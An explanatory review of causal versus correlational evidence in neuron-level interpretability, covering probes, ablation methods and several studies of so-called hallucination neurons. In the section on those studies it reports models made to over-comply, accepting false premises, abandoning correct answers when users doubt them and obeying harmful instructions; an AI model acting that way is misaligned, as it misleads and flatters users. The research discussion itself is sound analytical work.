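# Telling Cause from Correlation in the Study of Individual Neurons in Neural Networks

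## What would make a claim about a neuron causal?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or text, into an output through layers of small, similar calculations, each called a *neuron*. A neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a *weight*, adds the products and a constant (the *bias*), and applies a simple fixed function to the total. The result is the neuron's *activation* on that input. In *The Tangled Web They Weave*, Bleher (2026) writes the calculation for a whole layer as a = σ(W·a′ + b), where a′ holds the previous layer's activations, W the weights and b the biases, and σ is the fixed function.

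A *training run* starts from random weights, feeds the network examples in batches, and adjusts the weights a little after each batch to reduce the errors. A *seed* is a number that fixes the run's random choices, including the starting weights and the order of the examples. A *checkpoint* is a copy of the weights that researchers save partway through the run. Some networks also have larger components that researchers treat as one piece. A *channel* in an image network applies the same detector at every position in the picture, and an *attention head* in a language model carries information from earlier words to later ones. *Unit* means any neuron, channel or head whose activity a researcher can measure and change.

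Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, has found many units whose activity correlates with something recognisable, such as pictures of dogs or sentences with a positive tone. A common tool for finding them is the *probe*, a simple classifier trained to recover some piece of information from activations. When a probe succeeds, the network sometimes does use the unit to handle that information, but a probe can be perfectly accurate even if the unit has no effect on the network's output.

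### Two neurons with the same signal

Suppose a network takes two whole numbers, i and j, each from 0 to 9. Neurons A and B both compute i + j. The output Y is 1 × A + 0 × B, so on the input (3, 4), A, B and Y all equal 7.

We can't tell neurons A and B apart by only observing this network, but we can by overwriting their values. If we hold B at 10 across all 100 input pairs, Y still averages 9, as it does without the intervention. Y also averages 9 if we hold B at 4. If we hold A at 10, however, Y is 10 on every input, and if we hold A at 4, Y is 4 on every input.

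| | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a probe for i + j | 100% | 100% |
| Average Y where the neuron happens to stand at 10, minus average Y where it happens to stand at 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Average Y when a researcher holds the neuron at 10, minus average Y when held at 4 | 6 | 0 |

The example simplifies one in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021), where a network adds three numbers. One hidden unit holds the sum of the first two, another holds the third number, and a further unit holds the sum of all three. Only the last of these units has a nonzero weight to the output. Probes recover the partial sum and the third number without error, so a researcher who trusted them would report, plausibly but wrongly, that the network adds the first two numbers and then adds the third.

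### Seeing, doing and imagining

The standard terms for the difference between the table's last two rows come from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. His *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) sorts causal questions into three levels, which later writers call the rungs of a ladder.

*Observation* (Pearl's word is association) concerns P(y | x), the probability of y among cases where x happens to hold. For example, sales records are enough to show that shoppers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss. *Intervention* concerns P(y | do(x)), the probability of y when somebody sets x. Sales records alone don't show what doubling the price would do, because past price rises happened under other conditions. A *counterfactual* concerns a single case that has already happened. If x′ held and y′ followed, would y have followed had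 x held instead? An example is whether the aspirin stopped this headache. According to Pearl, information from one level can answer questions at that level and below, but never above.

For a unit, the basic interventional quantity is the average effect

E[Y | do(unit = a)] − E[Y | do(unit = b)],

where E is an average over inputs and do( ) marks that a researcher overwrote the activation and let everything downstream respond. This is the same contrast that a trial in medicine or social policy estimates. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) illustrates it with unemployed workers: the rate of depressive symptoms if all of them got an invitation to a job-search workshop, minus the rate if all of them got a booklet.

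Neuron B scores 6 on observation and 0 on intervention because of a *confounder*, a third factor that influences both the supposed cause and the effect. Here the confounder is the input pair, which determines B and also determines Y through A. A is a *mediator*, meaning that it lies on the path from the input to the output. B is a by-product of the input and does not affect Y. *Incorporating structural uncertainty in causal decision making* (2025) explains that E[Y | do(X = x)] and E[Y | X = x] differ whenever X and Y share a common cause that the analyst has not controlled for.

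Epidemiologists adjust for a confounder they can measure by comparing people who share the same value of it and then averaging over its values. This method is mostly useless inside a trained network because the confounder is the input, which fixes every activation exactly. No two cases have the same input but different activations, so a researcher who wants to compare such cases has to create them by overwriting the activation.

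### Three claims that need three experiments

Suppose a network that labels photographs has a neuron that activates strongly on dogs and weakly on everything else. People make three different causal claims about neurons like this, often in the same paragraph.

The claim "this neuron drives the label 'dog' in this network" is about one neuron in one trained network, so testing it requires changing that neuron and observing the labels. The crudest way to do this is ablation, which removes the neuron's contribution. If ablating it changes the labels on dog pictures no more than ablating some other neuron does, the result counts against the claim.

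The claim *networks need neurons like this to classify well* is about a kind of property, here *class selectivity*, meaning how much more strongly a unit responds to one class than to the others. Ablation can't settle this claim because, as Leavitt and Morcos (2020) explain in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, training adjusted every other weight with the neuron present. Removing the neuron shows what happens when a network loses a part it was trained with. It doesn't show whether selectivity helps in the first place, or whether a network that never learned it would have found another way to classify well. Testing the claim requires training networks with less or more selectivity and comparing how well they perform.

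Some causal claims are about training, such as *this neuron became the dog neuron because of the weights it started with*. The supposed cause is a property of the network early in training, and the effect is what the neuron, or the whole network, later becomes. Experiments on the finished network can't test such a claim, so the researcher has to change the early property and run the training again.

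Each of the three can be true or false regardless of the others. For example, the dog neuron might drive the label in this network while other networks, trained to avoid such neurons, classify just as well, and the neuron's starting weights might not have affected how it developed.

Each claim can also be one of necessity or of sufficiency. A unit or property is *necessary* if the behaviour fails without it, and *sufficient* if it alone brings the behaviour about. *Probabilities of Causation* (2013) defines both using counterfactuals of the form "Y would be y, had X been x". Evaluating one means replacing the equation that normally determines X with the constant x. The probability of necessity is the probability that, in cases where cause and effect both occurred, the effect would not have occurred without the cause. The probability of sufficiency is the probability that, in cases where neither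 occurred, adding the cause would have produced the effect.

Suppose the output Y of the two-neuron network is the larger of A and B instead of A alone. On the input (3, 4), both neurons are at 7, so holding either one at 0 leaves Y at 7. Holding both at 0 makes Y fall to 0. Neither neuron is necessary, and a researcher who tests them one at a time will report that neither matters, although together they completely determine the output. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) treats this situation, called *overdetermination*, as one that methods systematically miss when they overwrite one thing and look for a change. But holding A at 12 raises Y to 12, so A alone is sufficient to raise the output. An experiment that raises a neuron's activation can therefore find an effect when one that sets it to zero finds none, and both results can be correct.

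### Why full access does not settle it

A network is much easier to experiment on than a patient or an economy. Geiger and colleagues call networks "completely closed and controlled systems", so the usual problem of unobserved variables does not arise. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) even treats the network's graph of computations as its causal graph, which describes how the program works and does not imply that the network has learned anything about causes in the world. Interventions are also exact. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) describes a small network that computes a true-or-false function. When the input is (0, 1), the first hidden neuron has the value −0.34 and the output is −1.2, which counts as "false". Overwriting only that neuron with 1.34 changes the output to 0.48, which counts as "true".

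So what is left to argue about? Quite a lot, it turns out.

Claiming that a neuron has *some* effect is almost useless. Bleher points out that intervening on single neurons reveals a causal link to all the neurons downstream, which only reproduces the network's wiring diagram. A useful claim needs to include the effect's size and direction and a comparison with other units. Effects also don't chain together reliably. A neuron can affect a second neuron, and the second can affect the output, while the first has no effect on the output, for instance because it changes the second only within a range where the output doesn't respond.

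The effect of holding a neuron at a fixed value also depends on which value is chosen. In the larger-of-the-two network, holding A at 0 doesn't change the output for (3, 4), but holding it at 12 does. Bleher warns that forcing activations to zero, which seems neutral, can leave the network in a combination of activations that no input would produce, and its behavior there may be a poor guide to how it normally behaves.

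The choice of inputs and interventions matters just as much. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) compressed one layer of a network that recognises handwritten digits from 512 units to 256, then measured how often the compressed and original networks agreed under matching interventions. Each intervention swapped some of the retained activations for those from a different image. The same two networks agreed 98.4% of the time when each activation had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 55.9% of the time when the chance was 50%. A claim that the compressed network is causally faithful therefore needs to specify the interventions used and the inputs averaged over.

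All of this concerns one training run. Training with a different seed produces a different network, where the corresponding unit may be in a different position or not exist. For a claim about networks in general, even an exact measurement in a single network is a sample of one.

More data won't fix any of these choices. Asiaee distinguishes *estimation*, calculating a number from a limited set of runs, from *identification*, establishing whether that number answers the causal question. Lin and Liu (2026) write in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* that "Validation is not identification", and they want every paper that makes a causal claim to list the assumptions it rests on and test at least one. In ten well-known papers, they found no section devoted to such assumptions and no test that could have falsified one, though three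 papers had partial sensitivity checks. They picked the ten by hand, so the result is weak evidence of how common the problem is. A follow-up on thirty papers also found no such section, but its coders worked from titles and abstracts, which are unlikely to show whether a paper has one.

### Saying in advance what would refute the claim

Leavitt and Morcos argue that much interpretability work goes wrong at an earlier stage, because researchers haven't said what result would count against their hypothesis. They present four drafts of one hypothesis.

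The first draft of the hypothesis is that feature-selective neurons are the "foundation" of how networks function. Nothing could refute this, because nobody knows what would be different if they were not the foundation. The second draft is that if selectivity matters, researchers should find selective neurons. This prediction could fail, but its success would be weak evidence, because some selective neurons might turn up by chance or exist without mattering. The third is that if selectivity is necessary for the best test accuracy, ablating selective neurons should lower accuracy. An experiment would refute this if accuracy did not fall. The fourth draft is specific enough that it would probably fail if the idea were wrong. It predicts that ablating neurons selective for curves should reduce accuracy on images that contain round objects, in proportion to how selective each neuron is. It also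 includes an alternative hypothesis, that if the network relies on patterns spread across many neurons, removing such a pattern should do more damage than removing single neurons.

Leavitt and Morcos say that this last version separates necessity from sufficiency. It is hard to see how, since both experiments remove something, and they themselves argue against ablation on the grounds that removal can't show sufficiency. Still, the draft does the main job of specifying in advance which numbers would count against the hypothesis and which would support its rival.

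Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, add a second requirement, that the evidence come from the same rung of Pearl's ladder as the claim. They use the example of a language model that refuses harmful requests. If activations in some layer predict refusal, a researcher may say that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes it. If overwriting those activations changes how often the model refuses, the researcher may say that intervening there changes refusal on the prompts tested. This doesn't show that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold for new ways of getting round the refusal. If the researcher identifies a change that would have made the model refuse a particular prompt it had answered, that finding supports a claim about that prompt only.

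Joshi and colleagues used language models to classify 186 claims from 50 papers and measure how often the wording was stronger than the evidence. About 53.5% of the claims used language from a higher rung than the method supports, most often by describing an intervention result with words like "encodes" or "the circuit". The figure falls to 47% if such words are treated as convention in doubtful cases, and the models agreed only moderately on which rung a claim's wording belonged on. The study measures only wording, and Joshi and colleagues state explicitly that it does not show the underlying findings to be unreliable.

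Their top rung may also be stricter than it needs to be. They class necessity as a counterfactual claim and hold that overwriting activations, by itself, gives only interventional evidence. Pearl separates those two rungs because nobody can take patients who received a drug and rerun them without it. But anyone can rerun a finished network with the same input and weights and one activation changed, and because the computation has no hidden randomness, the second run is what would have happened. The caution still applies when the claim is about a concept such as honesty, for which nobody has the equations, or when a researcher extends one prompt's result to others. Claims about where a unit came from can also be tested with a rerun, but this requires training a new network from different starting weights.

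## If a neuron's activity predicts a behaviour, does it produce it?

Researchers usually begin by finding that a neuron is more active when a model behaves in a certain way, then ask whether the neuron helps produce that behaviour. In the two-neuron network, neuron B predicted the output perfectly but had no effect on it. It is easier to mistake prediction for causation in large networks, because a search through hundreds of thousands of neurons will nearly always find some that predict the behaviour well.

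### How researchers find predictive neurons

The simplest way to find neurons that predict a behaviour is to collect cases where the model showed the behaviour and cases where it didn't, average each neuron's activation within each group, and rank the neurons by the difference. This treats each neuron separately, so the top of the list may hold dozens of neurons that carry the same information.

A *sparse probe* weighs all the neurons at once and estimates the probability of the behaviour as σ(θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + …), where each x is a score for one neuron's activity, each θ is that neuron's weight in the probe, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training minimises the prediction error plus an *L1 penalty*, λ(|θ₁| + |θ₂| + …). The penalty drives most of the weights to exactly zero, and the researcher reports the neurons with nonzero weights. A larger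 λ leaves fewer of them. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) started with the 348,160 neurons of Gemma 3 4B, a small language model from Google, and ended up with sets of four to ten.

### Why a good predictor may not be a cause

Neuroscientists encountered this problem earlier with probes that read brain scans. *Causal and anti-causal learning in pattern recognition for neuroimaging* (2015) gives two counterexamples. In one, a hidden confounder drives two brain signals and a person's response, so the best probe uses both signals, though neither affects the response. In the other, signal 2 drives signal 1, which drives the response. Signal 2 adds no information once the probe has signal 1, so the probe ignores signal 2 even though it is a cause of the response. The second case should be common in neural networks, where early layers affect the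 output through later ones.

The size of a neuron's weight in a probe doesn't show whether the neuron produces the behaviour either, as *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* (2015) explains. Suppose neuron 1 has the activation s + n, where s is 1 when the behaviour occurs and 0 otherwise, and n is fluctuation unrelated to the behaviour. Neuron 2 has the activation n. Subtracting neuron 2 from neuron 1 recovers s exactly, so the probe gives the two neurons weights of equal size, even though neuron 2's activity has nothing to do with the behaviour.

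With so many neurons to test, some will also appear to predict a behaviour by chance. If none of Gemma's 348,160 neurons had any relation to the behaviour, about 17,400 would still pass a significance test at the usual 5% level. Testing the finished probe on new examples shows whether the probe as a whole predicts the behaviour, but not whether each neuron on the list is related to it.

The L1 penalty causes another problem when neurons are correlated. Suppose two neurons always have the same activation, and the best probe needs a total weight of 2 on the pair. The L1 penalty is 2 whether the weights are (2, 0), (1, 1) or (0, 2), so it favours neither neuron. If the neurons are near copies instead, the whole weight tends to go to whichever one happened to predict the behaviour slightly better in that sample. An *L2 penalty*, which sums the squared weights, is 4, 2 and 4 for the same options,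 so it spreads the weight evenly. If only one of the two neurons affects the output, an L1 probe may well select the other.

### Findings from networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond, because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for the number of places they tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar test on BERT, an older language model, after replacing all its weights with random numbers. Some patterns in its activations still correlated with whether film reviews were positive or negative, and a probe could classify the reviews better than chance.

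A correction for the number of tests should remove the weak correlations. The probe's success is harder to dismiss, because it reflects something real. Different words go into the network, so different numbers come out, and a probe can learn to use them even though the network hasn't learned anything about sentiment. The proposed remedy is to train the same probe on many randomized copies of the network and calculate

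p = (1 + number of copies on which the probe does at least as well) / (1 + number of copies).

With 100 randomized copies of BERT, the results depended on the property probed. Probes for sentiment did much better than chance at every layer of the trained network, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on the randomized copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech passed the test only in the middle layers. In Pythia-160m, a small model, the word representations that enter the first layer already explained about 45% of the variation in the latitude and longitude of named places. The trained model's final layers did clearly better than randomized layers given the same representations, so training had added something there.

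These probes read whole layers, so the results don't refute any claim about a particular neuron. They do show that comparing a predictive finding with chance is not enough. Predicting better than chance shows that the information is present, but it may be present simply because it was in the input.

### When predictive and causal rankings disagree

Researchers can also rank neurons by the effect of changing them, and compare that ranking with the one based on prediction. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (2021) does this for grammatical properties of words. The top neurons from one ranking method predicted the property accurately, but the method did worse than other methods when researchers tested the rankings by intervening on the neurons.

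In *Much Easier Said than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) removed groups of units from four image networks. They found only a weak relationship between the units that probes pick out and the units whose removal damages performance. A unit's selectivity combined with its average activity predicted the damage better. This makes sense because removing a unit whose activity is almost always near zero changes little, however selective the unit is. Hayne and colleagues suspect that probes work as well as they do because the two groups partly overlap.

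Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, compared causal and predictive rankings of neurons in five recent language models. "Neuron" here means a single number in an attention head's output. Each prompt contained a website's name and its IP address, and the model had to copy out one of them. The causal ranking ordered neurons by how far the probability of the correct answer fell when the researchers set them to zero. The predictive ranking ordered them by *information gain*, which is how much a neuron's activation reduces uncertainty about whether the prompt is one of these copying prompts or a sum such as 67 + 14. The two rankings put the same neuron first in only one of the five models.

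This overstates the conflict somewhat. In three of the other four models, the two top neurons were in the same head, and the rankings measure different things. Many features distinguish a website record from an arithmetic problem, but the model needs few of them to copy an address.

A neuron can also help produce a behaviour without reliably predicting it. Kadir and colleagues built detectors from the top causal neuron in each model and scored them by *AUC*, the probability that a detector rates a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). In one model, Qwen3-8B, the top causal neuron had an AUC of 0.665, no better than a neuron picked at random. Four of the five detectors scored 0.969 or higher on data like that used to find them. On records from another source, three of the five fell below 0.5, including one that dropped from 1.000 to 0.285. Detectors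 built from whole heads stayed at 0.971 or above. These results come from one run per model.

Similar gaps appear for *directions*, which are weighted combinations of many neurons. In *Representation Without Control* (2026), a probe could read from Gemma's activations whether an earlier gain or loss was realized or only on paper, but pushing the activations along the corresponding direction did not reliably change the model's choices about risk. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), a detector used Gemma's activations to separate made-up names from real ones with an AUC of 1.000, yet Gemma invented facts about the made-up ones most of the time. A Llama model, from Meta, had much the same internal geometry but refused to answer questions about the made-up names. Information about which names were fake must have affected Llama's output, but apparently not along the direction the detector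 used.

### The original claim about hallucination neurons

A language model *hallucinates* when it gives a fluent, confident answer that is false. *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) claims that fewer than one in a thousand neurons predict whether a model will hallucinate, that changing these neurons changes the model's behaviour, and that they arise in *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text.

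The researchers asked a model each trivia question ten times, with some randomness in its answers. They kept 1,000 questions that it always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong, leaving out questions it declined to answer. Another model, GPT-4o, marked the words that contained the answer, so that filler such as "The answer is" would not dilute the signal.

Each neuron then received a score called CETT:

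CETT = ‖z·w‖ / ‖h‖,

where z is the neuron's activation, w is the list of weights by which it feeds into the layer's output, h is that layer's total output, and ‖ ‖ means length. A neuron that adds a vector of length 0.2 to an output of length 10 scores 0.02. Gao and colleagues call this a measure of causal efficacy, which is generous. It measures how much a neuron adds to its own layer and says nothing about the answer. It also ignores direction, so two neurons that cancel each other exactly can both score highly.

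An L1 probe learned to distinguish the answer words of wrong answers from all other words, including the answer words of right answers and the filler in both. The hallucination neurons are those with positive weights in the probe. In six models, the resulting classifiers recognized wrong answers to trivia questions with 70.1% to 83.6% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. They also worked on biomedical questions and, in most models, on questions about things that don't exist.

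Classifiers built from the same number of *randomly chosen* neurons reached 56.1% to 68.4% on the trivia questions. For Mistral-7B, random neurons identified answers about nonexistent things 80.9% of the time, against 91.1% for the selected ones. So the selected neurons are better predictors, but information about hallucination is available almost everywhere in the network. One likely reason is that the questions a model always gets wrong tend to be about obscure things, and an unusual name affects many activations. The test on randomized networks would help check this. If a probe could identify the wrong answers after the same text had passed through a network with random weights, it would be responding to the text.

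To test for causation, Gao and colleagues multiplied the neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3 and measured how often the models accepted a false premise, followed a misleading passage, dropped a correct answer when the user doubted it, and obeyed a harmful instruction. Compliance generally rose with the factor, though it sometimes dipped along the way. The average slope was about 3.0 in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons drive *over-compliance*, a tendency to give users what they seem to want, and that hallucination is one form of it.

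This is an interesting hypothesis, but the researchers used random neurons as a comparison only for detection, not for scaling. Tripling the activations of any group of neurons might make a model worse at resisting bad prompts, and the researchers suggest that strong scaling may push the model into unfamiliar states. None of the four tests measures ordinary factual errors either. The selection also depended on the outcome of one intervention, because the researchers chose λ partly by how well the model answered trivia questions with the neurons suppressed. The bias is probably small because it affects a single setting, but it makes good trivia performance after suppression weak evidence.

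The claim about pretraining rests on two observations. The probes still predicted hallucination, without retraining, in the *base models*, the versions from before developers trained them to follow instructions. The neurons' weights also changed less than most during that later training. These are reasonable evidence that the predictive signal is older than instruction training, but they don't show that the neurons influenced answers in the base models. Gao and colleagues also trace the neurons to the pretraining objective, which rewards fluent text whether or not it is true. That is a claim about what training with a different objective would have produced, and they didn't train a model that way.

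### Does the signal carry over to other subjects?

Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, trained separate L1 probes on general knowledge, law, finance, science, moral judgement and computer code in each of five models, then tested each probe on all six subjects. The average AUC was 0.783 on the probe's own subject and 0.563 on the others. Probes transferred fairly well between law and science, with an AUC of about 0.7, but some other pairs scored far below chance. In one model, a probe trained on code had an AUC of 0.210 on moral judgement, which means it usually gave right answers a higher hallucination score than wrong ones.

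Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that different subjects involve different hallucination mechanisms, but their design doesn't rule out the possibility that the neurons just track particular answers. Several of the tasks are classification or multiple choice, where "hallucination" just means a wrong answer. If a model tends to say "acceptable" too often in moral questions, any neuron that tracks that answer will predict its errors there, but will be useless or misleading for predicting errors in code. Some of the test sets were also small, with as few as 26 examples.

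The result doesn't contradict the wider transfer that Gao and colleagues found, since they tested transfer between sets of open factual questions. Cavus and colleagues also used only such sets and found transfer in all six directions they tried, with AUCs from 0.626 to 0.868. A hallucination detector seems to work on the kind of questions used to build it and on others close to them.

Vaddi and Vaddi also tested whether the neurons cause hallucination, using 200 new questions per subject in three models. Setting the neurons to zero changed the hallucination rate by +0.0019 (p = 0.316). If all the questions count equally, that is about seven extra wrong answers in 3,600, whereas removing a cause of hallucination should reduce wrong answers. Tripling the activations changed the rate by −0.0006, and the same treatment of random neurons changed it by about zero. Vaddi and Vaddi call the neurons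 diagnostic markers rather than causal levers. The evidence supports this for factual accuracy. But most of these tasks could not have revealed a change in over-compliance, because a model that must choose between fixed options has little room to admit ignorance.

### Would other neurons have done as well?

Cavus and colleagues repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B and in MedGemma, a medical version of the same model, and proposed five checks for any claim that a behaviour is located in a few neurons.

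They first looked for possible substitutes by finding, for each selected neuron, the unselected neuron whose activity was most strongly correlated with it. Across three sets of questions, this correlation was above 0.7 in absolute value for 19 of the 22 selected neurons. They give no such figure for randomly chosen neurons, so the selected ones may not be unusual in this. But the L1 problem arises whenever good substitutes exist, even if most neurons have them.

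Refitting the probe on resampled data showed how much the list of neurons depends on the sample. The measure was *Jaccard similarity*, the number of neurons two lists share divided by the number that appear on either. It averaged 0.47 for TriviaQA (the trivia questions that Gao and colleagues also used), 0.69 for biomedical questions and 0.45 for web search questions. For two lists of ten neurons, 0.47 means that they share six or seven. Vaddi and Vaddi got almost the same number, 0.467, by changing only the random seed, and took it as a sign that the neurons were genuine. Cavus and colleagues treat anything under 0.7 as a warning. Both readings can be right. Lists drawn at random from hundreds of thousands of neurons would almost never overlap this much, so there is a real signal, but a third or more of the neurons on a list can change from one fit to the next.

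Replacing the L1 penalty with an L2 penalty changed the list far more. Only one of ten trivia neurons, two of eight biomedical neurons and none of the four web-question neurons remained among the top-ranked. The trivia and biomedical lists shared four neurons, but no neuron appeared on all three lists. Neuron 4146 in layer 16 appeared for both trivia and biomedical questions in Gemma and again in MedGemma, which makes it the obvious candidate for a single-neuron experiment, but none of these studies includes one.

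### What the causal table shows

The remaining check is an intervention. Cavus and colleagues multiplied the selected neurons' activations by 0 or by 2, and also suppressed equally many random neurons from the same layers. Each condition used 500 questions and five seeds. These are the shares of correct answers:

| | Gemma, trivia | MedGemma, biomedical |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.496 | 0.486 |
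| Selected neurons suppressed | 0.472 | 0.477 |
| Random neurons suppressed | 0.482 | 0.504 |
| Selected neurons doubled | 0.490 | 0.467 |
| p-value, suppressed against no change | < 0.001 | 0.026 |

They conclude that suppressing the selected neurons has a significant effect that random neurons do not reproduce. The table doesn't support that.

In Gemma, suppressing the selected neurons lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points (12 answers in 500), while suppressing random neurons lowered it by 1.4 points (7 answers). Switching off any nine neurons in those layers would therefore cause more than half of the drop, and at most 1 point (5 answers) is specific to the selected ones.

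The p-values apply to the whole drop in accuracy between the unchanged model and the model with the selected neurons suppressed. They come from McNemar's test, which counts the questions that changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right, and checks whether the two counts differ by more than chance would explain. A small p-value therefore shows that suppressing these neurons has an effect, but not that the effect is larger than that of suppressing random neurons. Testing that would require comparing the selected neurons with random ones, ideally with many random sets, to see where the selected set falls among them. The table gives no margin of error for the random condition, so we can't tell whether the 1-point difference exceeds the noise. MedGemma's results suggest caution, because random suppression *raised* its accuracy by 1.8 points, twice the size of the drop that counts as significant.

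If these neurons produced false answers, suppressing them should raise accuracy and doubling their activity should lower it. In both models, both changes lowered accuracy, as one would expect if any disturbance did a little harm.

There are two possible defences of the hypothesis. First, Cavus and colleagues counted refusals as wrong answers. If suppression made the model say "I don't know" where it would otherwise have guessed, it would lose some lucky guesses, and accuracy would fall even as hallucination became rarer. Separate counts of refusals and false answers would show whether this happened, but the table has only accuracy. Second, Gao and colleagues intervened only on neurons with positive weights, which are more active during hallucination, whereas Cavus and colleagues kept every neuron with a nonzero weight. Their set may therefore include some neurons that are more active when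 the answer is right, and it is unclear whether suppressing such a mixture should raise or lower accuracy. Even if either defence holds, the experiment is not evidence for the hypothesis. Cavus and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not test general ability, so suppression may simply have damaged the model.

### How far the studies can be reconciled

Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, tried to make the selection of neurons more stable before intervening. They studied false references to scientific papers in a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Their probe used an *elastic net*, which mixes L1 and L2 penalties. They fitted it to 20 resampled datasets and kept only the neurons selected in more than 60% of the fits. When they shuffled the labels and repeated the procedure, no neuron met this threshold. They did this separately for titles, authors, years,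 venues and the papers' identification numbers.

Suppressing the neurons for titles raised the share of correct titles from 76.3% to 82.8%, and suppressing those for authors raised the share of correct author lists from 17.5% to 23.7%. Both changes are in the direction the hypothesis predicts. But suppressing the neurons for venues lowered the share of correct venues by 6.1 points, and suppressing those for years lowered the share of correct years by 2.0 points. Each condition also had only about 100 references, so a gain of 6 points is six or seven references.

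Chen and colleagues compared the selected neurons with random ones, and the selected ones did better in four of the five fields (p = 0.062). This is less reassuring than it looks, because suppressing random neurons cut the share of correct titles to 59.9%, so a set of neurons with no effect would also have done better than the random ones. Quadrupling the activations of the title neurons reduced correct titles to 4.7%, but it also reduced correct author lists to zero, and Chen and colleagues ran no matching experiment with random neurons.

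| | What the researchers measured | Effect of zeroing the selected neurons | Effect of zeroing random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Compliance on four tests | Compliance generally falls | No such control |
| Vaddi and Vaddi | Hallucination rate in six subjects | +0.2 points | About 0 |
| Cavus and colleagues | Accuracy on trivia, Gemma | −2.4 points | −1.4 points |
| Chen and colleagues | Accuracy of titles in references | +6.5 points | −16.4 points |

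Much of the disagreement comes from the second column. A neuron could make a model more compliant without making it less accurate on trivia, so the result in the first row is compatible with those in the next two. The sets of neurons also differ. The proportion that Gao and colleagues report works out at about 35 neurons in Gemma 3 4B, compared with nine for Cavus and colleagues. Cavus and colleagues also labelled whole responses rather than only the answer words. The effects of random neurons range from zero to 16 points, which is a reason to distrust any of these experiments that did not test random neurons.

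Four groups, using different models and somewhat different scores, could all predict false answers from a small number of neurons, at least for questions similar to those used in training. The evidence that these neurons cause false answers is much weaker. Where researchers measured factual accuracy with a random control, the effect specific to these neurons was zero, about 1 point of uncertain significance, or mixed on about 100 references. The effect on compliance may be larger, but it was measured without a control. The lists of selected neurons also change too much with the sample and the penalty for anyone to say that hallucination happens in these particular neurons.

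Cavus and colleagues suggest a better control: suppressing neurons that the probe left out but that correlate strongly with the ones it selected. If this changed the model's answers just as much, the selected neurons would be one sample from a larger group that produces the behaviour. If it changed nothing, while suppressing the selected neurons still changed the answers, the probe would have found something more specific than its unstable lists suggest.

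## What does switching a neuron off show?

Most tests of hallucination neurons used ablation. The researcher chooses the units and a value to replace their activations, then runs the network on a set of inputs with that value held fixed. As a *matched random control*, the researcher does the same to an equal number of randomly chosen units from the same layers. The useful result is the difference between the two drops in performance.

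Comparing the chosen neurons with one random set is rarely enough. If the chosen neurons were no different from the rest, there would still be a one in six chance that switching them off did more damage than switching off any of five random sets, so that result is weak evidence unless the gap is large. With 99 random sets, the chance would be one in a hundred.

### The choice of replacement value

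Suppose a network sorts photographs of cats and dogs. Neuron C has an activation of 9 on every cat and 11 on every dog, and the network outputs "dog" when C − 10 is above zero. A later neuron, D, computes max(0, 5 − C), so it is 0 on every photograph.

| Replacement for C | Value of C | C − 10 | Neuron D |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 (cat) or 11 (dog) | −1 or +1 | 0 |
| Zero | 0 | −10 | 5 |
| Mean | 10 | 0 | 0 |
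| Value from a random photograph | 9 or 11 | −1 or +1, whatever the picture shows | 0 |

*Zero ablation* sets C's output to zero, which removes both the information about the animal and the constant level of about 10 that the rest of the network depends on. The network then labels every picture a cat, with a score ten times larger than any photograph would normally produce. Zeroing C also switches on D. Because D never activated during training, the weights leading out of it were never adjusted, so its effect on the output depends on their arbitrary starting values. A researcher who saw the damage might attribute it to the loss of C's information.

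*Mean ablation* sets C to its average activation, so it tests whether the network needs C to vary between inputs. The mean can be an unnatural value too, since no photograph gives C an activation of 10. *Resample ablation* replaces C's value with the one it has on a random input, so it tests what happens when C carries information about the wrong picture. Each neuron's value is then realistic, but the combination may not be. For example, C may indicate a dog while every other neuron indicates a cat. Resample ablation is also noisy. *The Hydra Effect* used values from 15 other prompts for each ablation and still found that the effect varied a lot from one to the next.

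Language models have a further complication. Each layer adds its output to a running total, the *residual stream*. At the end, the model divides this total by a number proportional to its length, then computes a score, or *logit*, for every possible next *token* (a word or part of a word). Removing a component usually shortens the total, so the model divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, write the change in the correct token's logit as

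(r − 1) × L + r × ΔD,

where L is the original logit, ΔD is the change in the removed component's own contribution, and r is the old divisor over the new one. Suppose that L is 10 and an attention head contributes 0.5 of it. If r is 1.02, removing the head changes the logit by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31, which understates what the head was contributing. If r is 1.06, the change is 0.6 − 0.53 = +0.07, and removing a helpful head *raises* the right answer's score.

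Rushing and Nanda observed such increases after zero ablation of a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, where only the divisor could change in response. For another head in that layer, they looked at the 2% of tokens to which it contributed most. The divisor shrank on about 91% of these tokens after resample ablation, 99% after mean ablation and all of them after zero ablation. Zero ablation therefore seems the worst default for language models, and a result that holds under all three methods is much more convincing than one that holds only under zero ablation.

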